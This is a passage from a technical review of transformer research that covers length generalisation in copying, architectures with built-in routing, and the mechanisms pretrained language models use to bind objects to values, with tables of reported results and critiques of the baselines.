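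Matching the last two tokens instead of one solves this example, but longer strings repeat pairs as well. The English alphabet has 676 letter pairs, so a random string of about 40 letters contains one repeated pair on average. A long enough string contains a repeat for any fixed number of matched tokens.

A model copying a string could use position to choose the right match, since the tenth token of the copy should come from the tenth token of the original. Hand-set weights can do this. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examines whether training finds a version that works on longer strings. It studies an idealised learner that fits the target function perfectly on all inputs up to half its maximum length. Among the transformers that fit, the learner picks one of the simplest, as measured by the number of layers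 and heads, the precision and the size of the weights.

They prove that with a large enough maximum length, this learner is also right on the other half, provided that one fixed algorithm computes the function at every length. The algorithm may use position only to find nearby tokens, such as the one to the left, or to mark a repeating pattern, such as every second token. An induction head meets this condition because it needs position only to find the token to the left, but copying by position doesn't, because the distance between a token and its copy grows with the string.

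No other algorithm of this kind can copy arbitrary strings either. In the proof, Alice again has the first half of the input, which contains the original string, and Bob has the second half. Since the algorithm can use position only in these limited ways, the keys in Alice's half fall into a fixed number of groups. She can send Bob one total per group, which takes only about log N bits for N tokens. An arbitrary string of N tokens contains on the order of N bits, so Bob can't reconstruct it.

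In Huang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on lengths up to 50 and tested on lengths 101 to 150 copied strings well when no token repeated, but poorly otherwise. Across 17 simple formal languages, the models generalised to the longer inputs on exactly the 13 that have such an algorithm. The theory doesn't strictly rule out success on the other tasks. For example, Vasylenko and colleagues' softmax models, trained at length 64, correctly copied 85.5% of strings of 4,096 tokens, although these strings may have contained few repeats.

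Huang and colleagues also multiply the attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, an assumption that removes most of the dispersion problem. The failures they describe therefore come from not finding the right position, rather than from not attending to it sharply enough.

### Copying in pretrained models

Language models have seen far more text than these small models, much of it with repeats. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tests whether that helps, using Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models copied strings of up to 50 characters almost perfectly, even with repeats. They were worse at copying backwards and at retrieving the token to the left of a given one, although the theory treats both directions alike. Veitsman and colleagues trace this to weaker attention heads for leftward retrieval.

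The models made errors when copying longer text, which consisted of shuffled Lorem ipsum paragraphs of about 500 tokens. The errors almost always began at ambiguous tokens, which are followed by different tokens in different places. An induction head would go wrong at the same points, so this is some evidence that the models copy with induction heads. The evidence would be weaker if most of the tokens were ambiguous, which is possible because Lorem ipsum reuses a small set of words.

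Veitsman and colleagues then fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens. It copied strings without repeats perfectly in both directions but made mistakes on strings with repeats. Retrieval from several matches also followed the theory, since the model could find the token next to the first match but not reliably the one next to the last.

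The first match is easier to find than the last because each position can check whether its token has appeared before, but can't attend to later tokens to check whether it will appear again. The hand-set variable lookup chose the latest match with a bonus that grew with position, and Huang and colleagues' restricted algorithms have no such bonus. Only one model was fine-tuned, so the result may not hold for much larger models or for models trained on much longer inputs.

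### How long the training strings must be

Huang and colleagues' guarantee doesn't include bounds on how long the training inputs have to be or how many are needed. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) give both in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*. They compare the trained model with a transformer that computes the target function exactly, and represent any disagreement between the two as a machine that reads a string one letter at a time. Each letter either leaves the machine in its current state or moves it to a new one, and the machine never returns to a state it has left. If the machine can change state at most C times and the models agree on every string up to length C, they agree on all longer strings.

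Shorter training strings give no guarantee, and strings that are barely long enough are very inefficient. One of the test tasks is to detect when all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared. A random 15-letter string contains all of them about three times in a million, so almost no training string of that length shows what happens afterwards. A random 60-letter string contains all of them 78% of the time. It uses four times as many tokens but is about 260,000 times as likely to be informative.

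Henry and colleagues show that, for an alphabet of $s$ letters, strings of length $C$ may require on the order of $s^C$ examples, and that lengthening the strings to $sC$ reduces this number by a factor of at least $s^C/2$. Beyond that length, adding examples helps more than lengthening them.

The bounds depend on several assumptions:

- The transformers store numbers with a fixed number of bits and have no position encodings, although the results extend to heads that read only a fixed window of recent tokens.
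- The learner picks weights that fit the training data perfectly, either arbitrarily or by sampling at random until it finds some. It doesn't use gradient descent.
- A model no larger than the one in training can compute the target function exactly.
- The training strings are uniformly random, or random in a similarly well-behaved way.

The bounds also can't give a usable training length for a real model. Henry and colleagues prove that any general bound of this type must grow at least in proportion to the number of values the number format can represent, about four billion for 32-bit numbers.

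The qualitative prediction nevertheless held in their experiments with ordinary gradient descent. They tested models on strings five times as long as those in training. With the total number of training tokens held fixed, fewer but longer strings often gave better accuracy. Harder target functions needed longer strings and more of them, while the size of the trained model made little difference. These results include only runs that fit the training data perfectly.

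### Do errors come from reading the wrong tokens?

*Attend or Perish* (2025) directly compares where a model attends with where it should. For each output token in six tasks, a solver marks the earlier tokens that a correct algorithm needs. Attention rollout combines the attention of all layers into one map, and the score is the share of that attention on the marked tokens. The model is a fine-tuned Llama with about 1 billion parameters, and the test inputs are mostly longer than those in training.

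| Task | Accuracy, training lengths | Accuracy, new lengths | Attention on needed tokens, training lengths | Attention on needed tokens, new lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable lookup | 100% | 0% | 0.167 | 0.038 |
| Reversing a string | 95.8% | 53.8% | 0.084 | 0.045 |
| Counting upwards | 100% | 65.7% | 0.443 | 0.377 |
| Tracking bits that change | 100% | 99.2% | 0.185 | 0.146 |

The most relevant task is variable lookup, in which the input assigns a bit to each of several letters and the model must give the bits for a string of letters. On the new inputs, the model got every string wrong, and its attention on the needed tokens fell by more than three quarters.

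Comparing right and wrong answers on new inputs is more informative, because those inputs are all outside the training range. The attention score was higher on correct answers than on wrong ones for both reversal (0.046 against 0.024) and counting (0.414 against 0.369). This is consistent with misrouting causing the errors, although the longest strings may simply have both lower scores and more errors. For tracking bits, the score was lower on correct answers (0.195) than on wrong ones (0.383), so those errors, which were under 1% of answers, seem to have another cause.

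Attention rollout doesn't account for the MLPs, so the needed information may have arrived despite a low score. A stronger test would be to force attention onto the marked tokens and check whether the errors disappear.

Position encodings are one possible source of misrouting in larger models. Most of these models use rotary encodings, which rotate the entries of queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so that the score depends on the distance between query and key. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) shows two ways this can fail. The fast-rotating entries can reverse which of two keys scores higher for a query when only the distance changes. The slow-rotating entries barely change between adjacent positions, so a head that relies on them can't distinguish neighbouring tokens.

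Wu, Du and Peng prove that, under certain conditions, a given score comparison must have at least one of two problems beyond some context length: reversed preferences or blurred positions. Across 49 long-context task settings, reasoning tasks suffered mainly from reversed preferences, and retrieval tasks from blurred positions. Rescaling the fast-rotating entries raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This shows that some long-context errors come from the scores themselves and can be reduced without further training.

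## Do explicit routing modules do better?

Many of the errors on longer inputs come from attention heads that read the wrong position, and an architecture can rule out some of these errors. Several groups have built routing into a network for this reason, and nearly all report better scores than a plain transformer, as Dietz and Klakow did for the SMFR. Such a score is good evidence for built-in routing only if the transformer was of similar size and was tuned separately. The strength of the evidence also depends on how much of the routing the designers supplied and whether the advantage appears outside synthetic tasks.

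### The Neural Data Router

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Neural Data Router*, started from a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly and made two changes. One is a copy gate, which lets a position pass through a layer unchanged:

$$h'=g\odot u+(1-g)\odot h.$$

Here $h$ is the old vector, $u$ is the new content, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. An ordinary layer has to output zero to keep the vector and subtract the old value to replace it, while the gate can keep or replace the vector directly. A small feed-forward network computes $g$ from the attention output, so a position can stay unchanged until another position's result is ready. At the start of training, $g$ is about 0.05, so every layer leaves the vectors nearly unchanged.

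The other change, geometric attention, makes a head prefer the closest match. It turns each score into a probability $P_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 that position $j$ matches position $i$'s query, and then computes

$$A_{ij}=P_{ij}\prod_{k\text{ closer than }j}(1-P_{ik}).$$

Suppose a query for `a` has two matches to its left, each with a probability of 0.95. The nearer match gets a weight of 0.95 and the farther one gets 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, while softmax would give them half each. Tokens farther left can't reduce the nearest match's weight, however many there are. Brösamle's soft version of LEMA uses the same scheme.

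Csordás and colleagues tested the model on three tasks, always on problems deeper than those in training:

- In compositional table lookup, the input `101 d a b` means "apply d to the symbol 101, then a, then b". There are eight symbols, and the functions are random tables. Training used up to five functions and the test nine or ten. In the backward version, the input is `b a d 101`.
- In arithmetic, the input is a nested expression of additions and multiplications modulo 10, with a depth of up to five in training and seven or eight in the test.
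- ListOps has the same depths, but its operations are minimum, maximum, median and sum modulo 10 over short lists.

The table gives accuracy on the deeper problems. The bidirectional LSTM is a recurrent network that reads the input from both ends.

| Model | Lookup, forward | Lookup, backward | Arithmetic | ListOps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Transformer | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
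| Transformer with relative positions | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Relative positions and copy gate | 0.99 | 0.19 | | |
| Choice of relative or absolute positions, and copy gate | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Geometric attention only | 0.16 | 0.15 | | |
| Geometric attention and copy gate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Neither change is enough alone. On lookup, geometric attention without the gate does little better than guessing, which is right one time in eight. The gate without geometric attention solves the forward version and fails on the backward one. The model reads its answer from the last position. The last function to run is next to that position in the forward version, but in the backward version it is at the other end of the input, at a distance that grows with the input's length. When Csordás and colleagues read the answer from the first position instead, the model scored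 0.17 forward and 1.00 backward. So the gated model probably did all the lookups correctly and failed only because the answer was read from the wrong position.

Adaptive computation time, which determines for each position the layer at which its output is final, can partly replace the copy gate. With it, a relative-position transformer without the gate reached 0.99 on forward lookup, but it needed twice as many training steps and still failed on backward lookup.

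The plain transformers in the table were at a disadvantage. Csordás and colleagues tuned them with an automated search, but the gated models were deeper, twice as wide, and had roughly three to six times as many weights. On lookup, the gated models had 14 layers and the ungated ones 11. Depth matters a lot here, since the Neural Data Router fell to 0.75 forward and 0.62 backward with 10 layers, although it still got every problem of the training depths right. On ListOps, the gated models had 20 layers and the ungated ones 6. By the paper's estimate, each ListOps operation takes two layers, so a 6-layer model can't work through even the deepest training problems one operation at a time.

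Csordás and colleagues report that they couldn't train ungated models of comparable size to do well even on ordinary test data. The copy gate therefore seems to help train deep networks with shared layers, which may be as important as its role in routing. The model had to learn its routing from final answers alone, but all three tasks are synthetic, and the designers chose the number of layers to suit the depth of each problem.

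### Learned routing falls short of supplied routing

A router can also choose between modules that do different things. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) splits a recurrent network into modules, each with its own state and update rule. At every time step, the modules compete through attention, and only the most relevant ones update. The modules exchange a little information through a second attention step. Goyal and colleagues report that the modules specialise and that the network generalises much better when some factors in the environment change after training.

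Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested whether such specialisation really happens and whether it helps. Each example in their synthetic data comes with a label that names a rule. In the simplest setting, the input is two numbers, and each rule is a different weighted sum of them. They compared four types of model:

| Model | What chooses the module |
|---|---|
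| Monolithic | nothing, since one network handles every rule |
| Modular | each module's own confidence, computed from the numbers and the label |
| Modular-op | a learned function of the label |
| GT-Modular | the label itself, which switches on the right module |

GT-Modular did much better than the others when there were many rules, but not when there were few. The modular systems that had to learn their routing beat the monolithic network only narrowly, even though their routing problem was about as easy as it can be. Modular-op only had to learn which module to assign to each label, and there were always as many modules as rules. Even so, in one example, one module was never active while another covered two rules.

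This failure is called module collapse. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (2019) lists it among the main challenges of routing, and *Modular Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, adds unstable training and overfitting. The router and the modules learn at the same time, so the router can send more examples to a module that is slightly better early on, which improves that module further and leaves the others untrained. Common remedies are to pick modules at random in early training or to penalise uneven use.

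Mittal and colleagues also point out that a monolithic network with enough capacity can compute anything the modular ones can. GT-Modular's advantage is therefore purely an inductive bias. However, all the models trained on an unlimited supply of new examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether modules reduce the number of examples needed, which is the main benefit people expect from them.

The routers in mixture-of-experts models, which include many large language models, do a different job from the block routing in this report. They choose which weights process a token but don't move any variable's value. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) describes them as activating a few expert networks for each input, or one per token in a variant called the Switch Transformer. On line 4 of the Python program, such a router could send the vector at c's position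 to an expert that is good at assignments, but the 7 would stay at b's position until an attention head fetched it.

At each step, the controller in *Modular Neural Computer* (2026) switches on exactly one module and outputs the addresses of the memory cells to read and write. It typically bases these choices on the step number and the size of the problem.

### Program instructions inside the layers

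*Emergent Discrete Controller Modules for Symbolic Planning in Transformers* (Rafiuddin and Khan, 2026) adds processor-like instructions to a 12-layer transformer. After every second layer, a controller reads a summary of all the tokens and picks one of five operations: ASSIGN, ADD, COMPARE, BRANCH or do nothing. The operation acts on eight registers, each a vector of 64 numbers, and the layer adds the change in the registers back into the token vectors. During training, the controller uses a blend of the five operations that gradually sharpens towards a single one.

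The models trained on inputs of 10 to 80 items. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers. "Soft selection" is the same architecture without the sharpening, so it always blends the operations.

| Task | Items | Transformer | Soft selection | Discrete selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 80 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 97.4 |
| Sorting | 320 | 38.7 | 66.3 | 91.6 |
| Adding a list | 320 | 41.2 | 72.9 | 93.8 |
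| Breadth-first search on a graph | 320 | 57.9 | 74.2 | 83.5 |

Soft selection is the most useful baseline because it has the same parts and nearly the same size. Rafiuddin and Khan matched the other baselines in depth and width as closely as they could, and the controllers add only about 6% to the computation. But the model may not learn the routing entirely on its own, because on synthetic tasks the training loss can include a term that rewards the correct sequence of operations.

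The results are hard to interpret because a pass through the model executes at most six operations, while adding 320 numbers one at a time takes hundreds. Most of the work must therefore happen in the ordinary layers or in the summary. The paper's proof that the model can run programs also doesn't apply, because the proof requires one controller per step.

The scores for adding a list are also surprising. According to the task description, the sum is a single output token. But the 80 numbers in a training list, each between 0 and 999, add up to at most 79,920, while the 320 in a test list add up to about 160,000 on average. Practically every correct test answer would then be a token that was never an answer in training, so a model would have had no examples to learn it from. Yet even the plain transformer reportedly got 41% right. Unless the output format differs from the description, these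 scores need another explanation.

The gains extend beyond synthetic tasks. On DROP, where answering questions about a paragraph requires counting, adding or comparing, the score rose from 81.2 to 88.0. On the numerical questions it rose from 78.3 to 85.1, and disabling the controllers in the trained model lowered that score to 79.0. So the model relied on its controllers, but this test doesn't show that they worked as a program, because removing any part a model has learned to use can lower its score.

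### Attention over three positions

Scoring triples of positions directly removes the pairwise restriction. In third-order attention, position $i$ gives a weight to every pair $(j,k)$, and the output is a weighted average of the products $v_j\odot v_k$. For 1,000 tokens, this requires a billion weights per head instead of a million.

Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025), in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*, found a cheaper version. Every position has three vectors $f$, $g$ and $h$, and the score of a triple is a sum of three pairwise terms:

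$$s_{ijk}=f_i\cdot g_j+g_j\cdot h_k+h_k\cdot f_i .$$

The exponential of a sum is a product, so $e^{s_{ijk}}$ splits into three factors that each depend on two positions. Summing over all $j$ and $k$ is then a matrix multiplication, and the layer never has to store the billion weights. The running time grows like $n^\omega$ for $n$ tokens, where $\omega$ is the exponent of the fastest possible matrix multiplication, at most about 2.37 according to the paper. Graphics cards normally use the ordinary cubic method, so in practice the savings come mostly from using less memory and from the cards' fast matrix multiplication.

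Pairwise terms are enough for Match3, the task of finding three numbers that sum to zero, here modulo $m$. A head can look for triples that sum to a target $\Sigma$ by giving each one the score $-(p_i+p_j+p_k-\Sigma)^2$, which is highest when the sum is right. Subtracting $\Sigma/3$ from each number turns this into $-(a+b+c)^2$, which expands to

$$-a^2-b^2-c^2-2ab-2bc-2ca.$$

No term involves more than two numbers. The only multiples of $m$ that three numbers between 1 and $m-1$ can sum to are $m$ and $2m$, so two heads solve the whole task. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that a single layer of ordinary attention must get larger as the input grows, even with infinite numerical precision.

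A Strassen head can also follow two pointers at once, while ordinary attention needs two layers. By the same reasoning, a single Strassen head in one layer could solve the Endpoint Selection Problem, which requires conditional block routing, from a fixed query. It would give the highest score to the selector paired with u if the selector is 1, and to the selector paired with v if it is 2. If the selector's value vector is all ones, the product is an unchanged copy of the chosen block.

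Kozachinskiy and colleagues also trained their mechanism on Match3 and three composition tasks, where it was clearly more accurate than standard attention and faster to train than other ways of scoring triples. All four tasks are synthetic, and a second layer of ordinary attention would solve one of them, function composition.

Amiraslani and Gao (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Attention*, combine pairwise and third-order attention in a mechanism called HOMA, in which a small MLP merges the two outputs. They trained one-layer models on Match3 with six or eight numbers, and on the parity of five chosen bits out of 16:

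| Attention | Match3, six numbers, width 64 | Match3, eight numbers, width 128 | Five-bit parity, width 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 83.0% | 73.1% | about 50% |
| Triples | 95.8% | 91.2% | 84.7% |
| Pairs and triples, added | 99.0% | 92.1% | 87.1% |
| Pairs and triples, merged by an MLP (HOMA) | 99.3% | 92.5% | 100% |

The models had the same width and training procedure, but Amiraslani and Gao left out the MLP that normally follows attention in the pairwise baseline, to isolate the effect of attention. The omission hardly matters on Match3, because triples do well there without any MLP, but it matters a lot on parity, where a standard layer can fetch the five bits with separate heads and compute their parity in its MLP. HOMA still scored 95.5% on five-bit parity when its third-order attention weights were replaced with equal ones, as long as it kept the merging MLP. So most of its advantage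 on parity doesn't come from choosing the right triples.

Amiraslani and Gao trained 12-layer models, this time with the usual MLPs, on three sets of protein data. The best pairwise model needed up to 52 times as many parameters to match HOMA in predicting the local shape of a protein chain, and up to 28 times as many in predicting which parts of the chain touch. HOMA's advantage shrank for the widest models, and there was little difference in predicting fluorescence. Third-order attention covered only a window of five positions, which suits proteins, where neighbouring units interact. Looking up a variable assigned hundreds of tokens earlier would still depend on the pairwise heads.

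### A tiny transformer that evaluates formulas

The strongest generalisation comes from the architecture with the most routing built in. Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, designed a one-layer looped transformer with 280 parameters for Boolean formulas. It evaluates ((1 ∨ 0) ∧ (∼0)), where ∨ is OR, ∧ is AND and ∼ is NOT, in two passes:

1. The model counts brackets from both ends to find the deepest parts of the formula, here (1 ∨ 0) and (∼0).
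2. Attention works within each of these parts separately and moves information only from operands to their operator. The vectors add up at the operator's position.
3. An MLP looks up the result, 1 for both parts, and writes it at the operator's position. A gate keeps the rest of the formula unchanged.
4. The second pass finds 1 ∧ 1, and the answer is 1. No brackets remain, so the model stops.

Ito and colleagues trained versions of this model from random weights on formulas of depth one and two. At depths 3 to 30, the trained models solved every test problem in Boolean logic, modular arithmetic and ListOps, with inputs of up to 41,389 tokens. All ten training runs succeeded on arithmetic, and nine of ten succeeded on each of the other tasks. The largest version has 4,416 parameters.

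The model only had to learn which tokens open and close a part, which types of token should interact, and the MLP's lookup table. Its designers built in the order of evaluation, the boundaries between parts and the copying of everything else. The model therefore depends on complete brackets, and Ito and colleagues note that it can't infer structure that isn't marked in the input.

The accuracy of ordinary looped transformers fell sharply at depth three, to between 10% and 23% on arithmetic, where guessing gives 10%. But Ito and colleagues gave these baselines the same hyperparameters as their own model, and on arithmetic and ListOps only one in five baseline runs learned even the training depths. Separate tuning would probably have helped more runs learn those depths, but perhaps not deeper formulas, since many wrong rules can fit just two training depths.

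The attention step also brings back the binding problem. It adds up the vectors in a part without recording their order, so (7 − 2) and (2 − 7) would give the MLP the same input. Ito and colleagues assume that order doesn't matter, which is true of their operations. For subtraction, or for a conditional like the one in the A-to-E rule, the model would need to record which operand is which. Their task also has no names or assignments, so the result shows that a transformer can learn to evaluate nested expressions exactly, but not that it can bind variables.

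### Changing only the fixed functions

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, kept the transformer's structure and changed only its nonlinear functions, the softmax and the GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU that many MLPs use). They replaced both with flexible curves fitted to one task, then froze the curves and trained new models from scratch. They compared these with baselines of the same size, tuning the baselines' width, depth and learning rate for each task, which makes this the fairest comparison in this section.

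The gains were large on toy tasks. Models with fitted curves learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster and varied less between training runs. A standard transformer failed completely at copying strings longer than those it was trained on. The fitted curves improved on a position encoding that already helps with this. Part of that gain came from longer examples, because Teney and colleagues trained the weights on strings of 2 to 10 tokens but fitted the curves on strings of up to 15, then tested on 16 to 20.

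Most curves helped only on the task they came from or a closely related one, and many did worse than the standard transformer on other tasks. This would explain why researchers rarely adopt special components beyond the toy tasks that motivated them.

On ordinary text and code, the gains were small but carried over between datasets. On a collection of children's stories, next-token accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +2.4 percentage points, depending on model size. Nearly all the benefit came from the MLPs. Replacing the softmax at best matched the baseline, and a search that started from an exact softmax barely moved away from it. The softmax, which does the routing, therefore seems close to the best option for language, at least among the alternatives that Teney and colleagues could represent. Their models had at most four layers, and they note that the effect of architecture may vanish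 with more data. That would fit Li and Webb's finding that architecture matters little once the training data are diverse enough.

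## How do pretrained language models bind names to values?

Language models such as Llama and Qwen have no built-in router, and they learn mostly from ordinary text. They can still answer questions like this one:

> The pen is in box K. The cup is in box R. The key is in box D. Which box is the cup in?

Each object stays in one box, but an ordinary induction head can't produce the answer. It would attend to the earlier "cup" and copy the next word, "is". The model needs some other way to link "cup" to the "R" a few words later.

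### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that the model marks the two members of each pair with matching tags, which they call binding IDs. In the box prompt, "cup" and "R" would both get tag 2. The model adds the tag to the word's own vector:

$$z_{\text{cup}}=f(\text{cup})+b(2),\qquad z_{R}=f'(R)+b'(2).$$

The vectors $b(2)$ and $b'(2)$ can differ, but the model pairs them. To answer the question, it looks for the box whose tag is paired with the cup's tag. Adding the vectors doesn't cause a superposition catastrophe here, because every word has its own token position, so each sum contains one word and one tag.

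Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-30B with texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They estimated the difference between the two tags from 500 samples, so that the individual names and countries averaged out. They then added this difference to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's, which swaps the tags without changing the words. Accuracy in the table is measured against the original text.

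| Intervention | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both the people's tags and the countries' tags restores the right answers because each person's tag matches the right country's tag again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. In the box prompt, swapping the tags of K and R should make the model answer that the cup is in box K.

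Tags estimated from one task also work on tasks about other subjects. In texts with three people, accuracy fell to about chance (33%) when Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags. It rose to 88% with tags estimated from the same task, 80% with tags from a task about fruits, and 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes. All sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA models used binding IDs, and the effect was stronger in larger models. The model solved one question-answering task in a different way, so the mechanism isn't universal.

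Binding IDs are less exact than computer memory addresses, where 101 is as distinct from 102 as it is from 9,000. Mixtures of known binding IDs often work as binding IDs too, but when two IDs are close together, accuracy in contexts with two people falls to about 50%, which is chance.

### The tags mostly record the order of mention

Tags 1 and 2 differ largely because of the order in which the pairs appear. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, gave several models texts that list seven boxes and their contents. In the middle layers, the vectors for the boxes were arranged along one direction in the order the boxes were listed.

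Dai and colleagues then pushed the first box's vector along this direction in equal steps, without changing the text. In one example, the boxes held, in order, coffee, a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat. After steps one to six, Llama 2 7B's answers for the first box were, in order, the stone, the map, the map again, the string, the watch and the meat. The repeated map shows that the code is continuous, so a step can be too small to reach the next place in the list.

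The order of mention seems to determine which tag a pair gets, and the later lookup compares tags, regardless of where they are. This would reconcile an order code with another of Feng and Steinhardt's results. When they changed the position encodings so that two names swapped places, the answers barely changed, but they did this after the model had already written the tags.

### Three ways to find the right box

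Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed that order alone explains the answers only for short lists. They found three mechanisms, which differ in the clue that reaches the last token of the question:

| Mechanism | Clue in the box prompt | What the model retrieves |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "second pair" | the box in the second pair |
| Lexical | "cup" | the box in the pair that contains the cup |
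| Reflexive | a pointer to "R" | the word that the pointer refers to |

The reflexive mechanism is useful for the reverse question, "What is in box R?" Attention only covers earlier tokens, and "cup" comes before "R", so the vector at "cup" can't record which box the cup is in. A later search for "R" won't find a match there. But the vector at "R" can hold a pointer back to "cup". The "R" in the question picks up this pointer, and the last token uses it to retrieve "cup".

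Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked this by blocking attention. When the answer was a box, accuracy stayed at 90% even if the object's name in the question could not attend to any of the listed objects or boxes. When the answer was an object, blocking attention from the box name in the question to its earlier mention and the token after that mention reduced accuracy to 6%.

In the box prompt, all three clues lead to R, so it can't show which one the model uses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of prompts in which the clues disagree. This takes at least four boxes, because a patch can also have no effect:

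| | Text | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | pen in K, cup in R, key in D, map in T | Where is the map? | T |
| Prompt 2 | pen in D, key in R, cup in K, map in T | Where is the cup? | K |

Researchers copied the vector at the last token of prompt 2 into the run on prompt 1, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. The cup is in the third pair of prompt 2, so a positional clue points to D, the third box in prompt 1. A lexical clue, "cup", points to R. A reflexive clue points to K, the answer to prompt 2. If the patch has no effect, the answer is still T.

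The model could also answer K if the patch had copied a finished answer instead of a pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ruled this out with a second prompt whose answer doesn't appear in prompt 1. The patch didn't produce that answer at the same layer, but it did one layer later. The earlier vector therefore held a pointer, which had nothing to refer to in prompt 1.

### How the mix changes along a list

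With 20 entries in the list, the positional clue alone decided the answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. There, the lexical clue dominated when the answer came last in its entry, and the reflexive clue dominated when the answer came first. When none of the three clues predicted the answer, the model usually chose one close to the place the positional clue indicated. The pattern held in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The positional clue weakened in the middle as the list grew from 3 to 20 entries, which explains why studies of two or three pairs had found little besides an order code.

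Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise the mix in one formula. If the three clues point to entries $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, the score of the answer in entry $i$ is

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N(i\mid i_P,\sigma^2)+w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}.$$

The positional term is a bell curve, and the other two are each a spike on a single entry. For example, if the curve has a width σ of half a place, the neighbouring entries get 14% of the peak score. If the width is two places, they get 88%, so the positional term barely distinguishes them from the entry at the peak. The fitted curve was narrow at the start of the list, wide in the middle and narrower at the end.

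On a scale where 1 means identical, this formula's predictions for Gemma 2 2B had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual output probabilities. An exact positional code alone scored 0.44, worse than giving every entry the same probability (0.50). However, these numbers come from patched runs in which the clues conflict. In ordinary prompts the clues agree, and the model consistently picked the right entry. The mix therefore shows how the model chooses an entry when the clues conflict, but not how often it makes mistakes.

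Unrelated sentences between the entries weakened the lexical clue and made the positional clue blurrier. With 10,000 tokens of padding, the positional clue almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first entry. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models miss information in the middle of long texts.

### Order and word inside one attention head

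The lexical and positional clues can also work together in a single attention head. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, used the fact that an attention score is a dot product. If a query splits into parts, so does the score:

$$q\cdot k=q_{\text{order}}\cdot k+q_{\text{word}}\cdot k+q_{\text{rest}}\cdot k .$$

They found the order part by comparing how queries relate to keys from the matching place in the list and to keys from other places, then keeping the directions in which those relationships differed. They found the word part in a similar way, by changing the object in the question. In Llama 3.1 8B, with nine objects in nine boxes, the order part took up two or three dimensions of a head's query space and the word part took up nine or ten.

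Lee and colleagues then swapped these parts between the keys of the right box and another box. Swapping either part moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random directions had a negligible effect. The two parts don't explain the whole score, and the method can find only features a researcher thinks to test for.

### Several facts about each object

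Suppose the prompt also gives each object's owner, for example "The cup is in box R and belongs to Ana." The tag "second object" now fits both R and Ana, so the model needs a second coordinate:

| | Relation 1: box | Relation 2: owner |
|---|---|---|
| Object 1: pen | K | Leo |
| Object 2: cup | R | Ana |
| Object 3: key | D | Max |

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found such a grid in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. In the middle layers, the vectors of the values lie roughly on a plane, with one direction encoding which object a value belongs to and the other encoding the relation. When Dai and colleagues moved a value's vector across the plane, the model's score for that value was highest inside the value's own cell. Disturbing the vectors along the plane reduced accuracy, but disturbing them in random directions had little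 or no effect.

The relation coordinate reflects more than position in the sentence. The grid kept its layout when Dai and colleagues shuffled the order of the facts about later objects, and relations with similar meanings ended up close together. But they tested the grid with analogies, such as "pen is to K as cup is to what?", because a model can answer a direct question without using the grid. The experiments therefore don't show how much the grid contributes to answering the original box question. They also don't explain how the model assigns the coordinates.

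### Training on images

In ordinary lists, position predicts the answer so well that a model may learn to use little else. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on texts such as "red circle, green triangle", followed by a label for each shape, and asked for the label of the red one. The model linked colors to shapes by position. Since "red" and "circle" were both in the first pair, it answered with the circle's label. It was always right on lists of up to eight shapes, the most it had seen in training, but averaged only 37.2% accuracy on longer lists.

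Buzeta and colleagues then trained the same model on pictures of the shapes, and after that on a mixture of pictures and text. The training examples still never contained more than eight shapes, but the model's accuracy on longer texts rose to 69.5%. Patching showed that the model now matched colours and shapes instead of places, probably because a shape can be anywhere in a picture, so its place doesn't help identify it.

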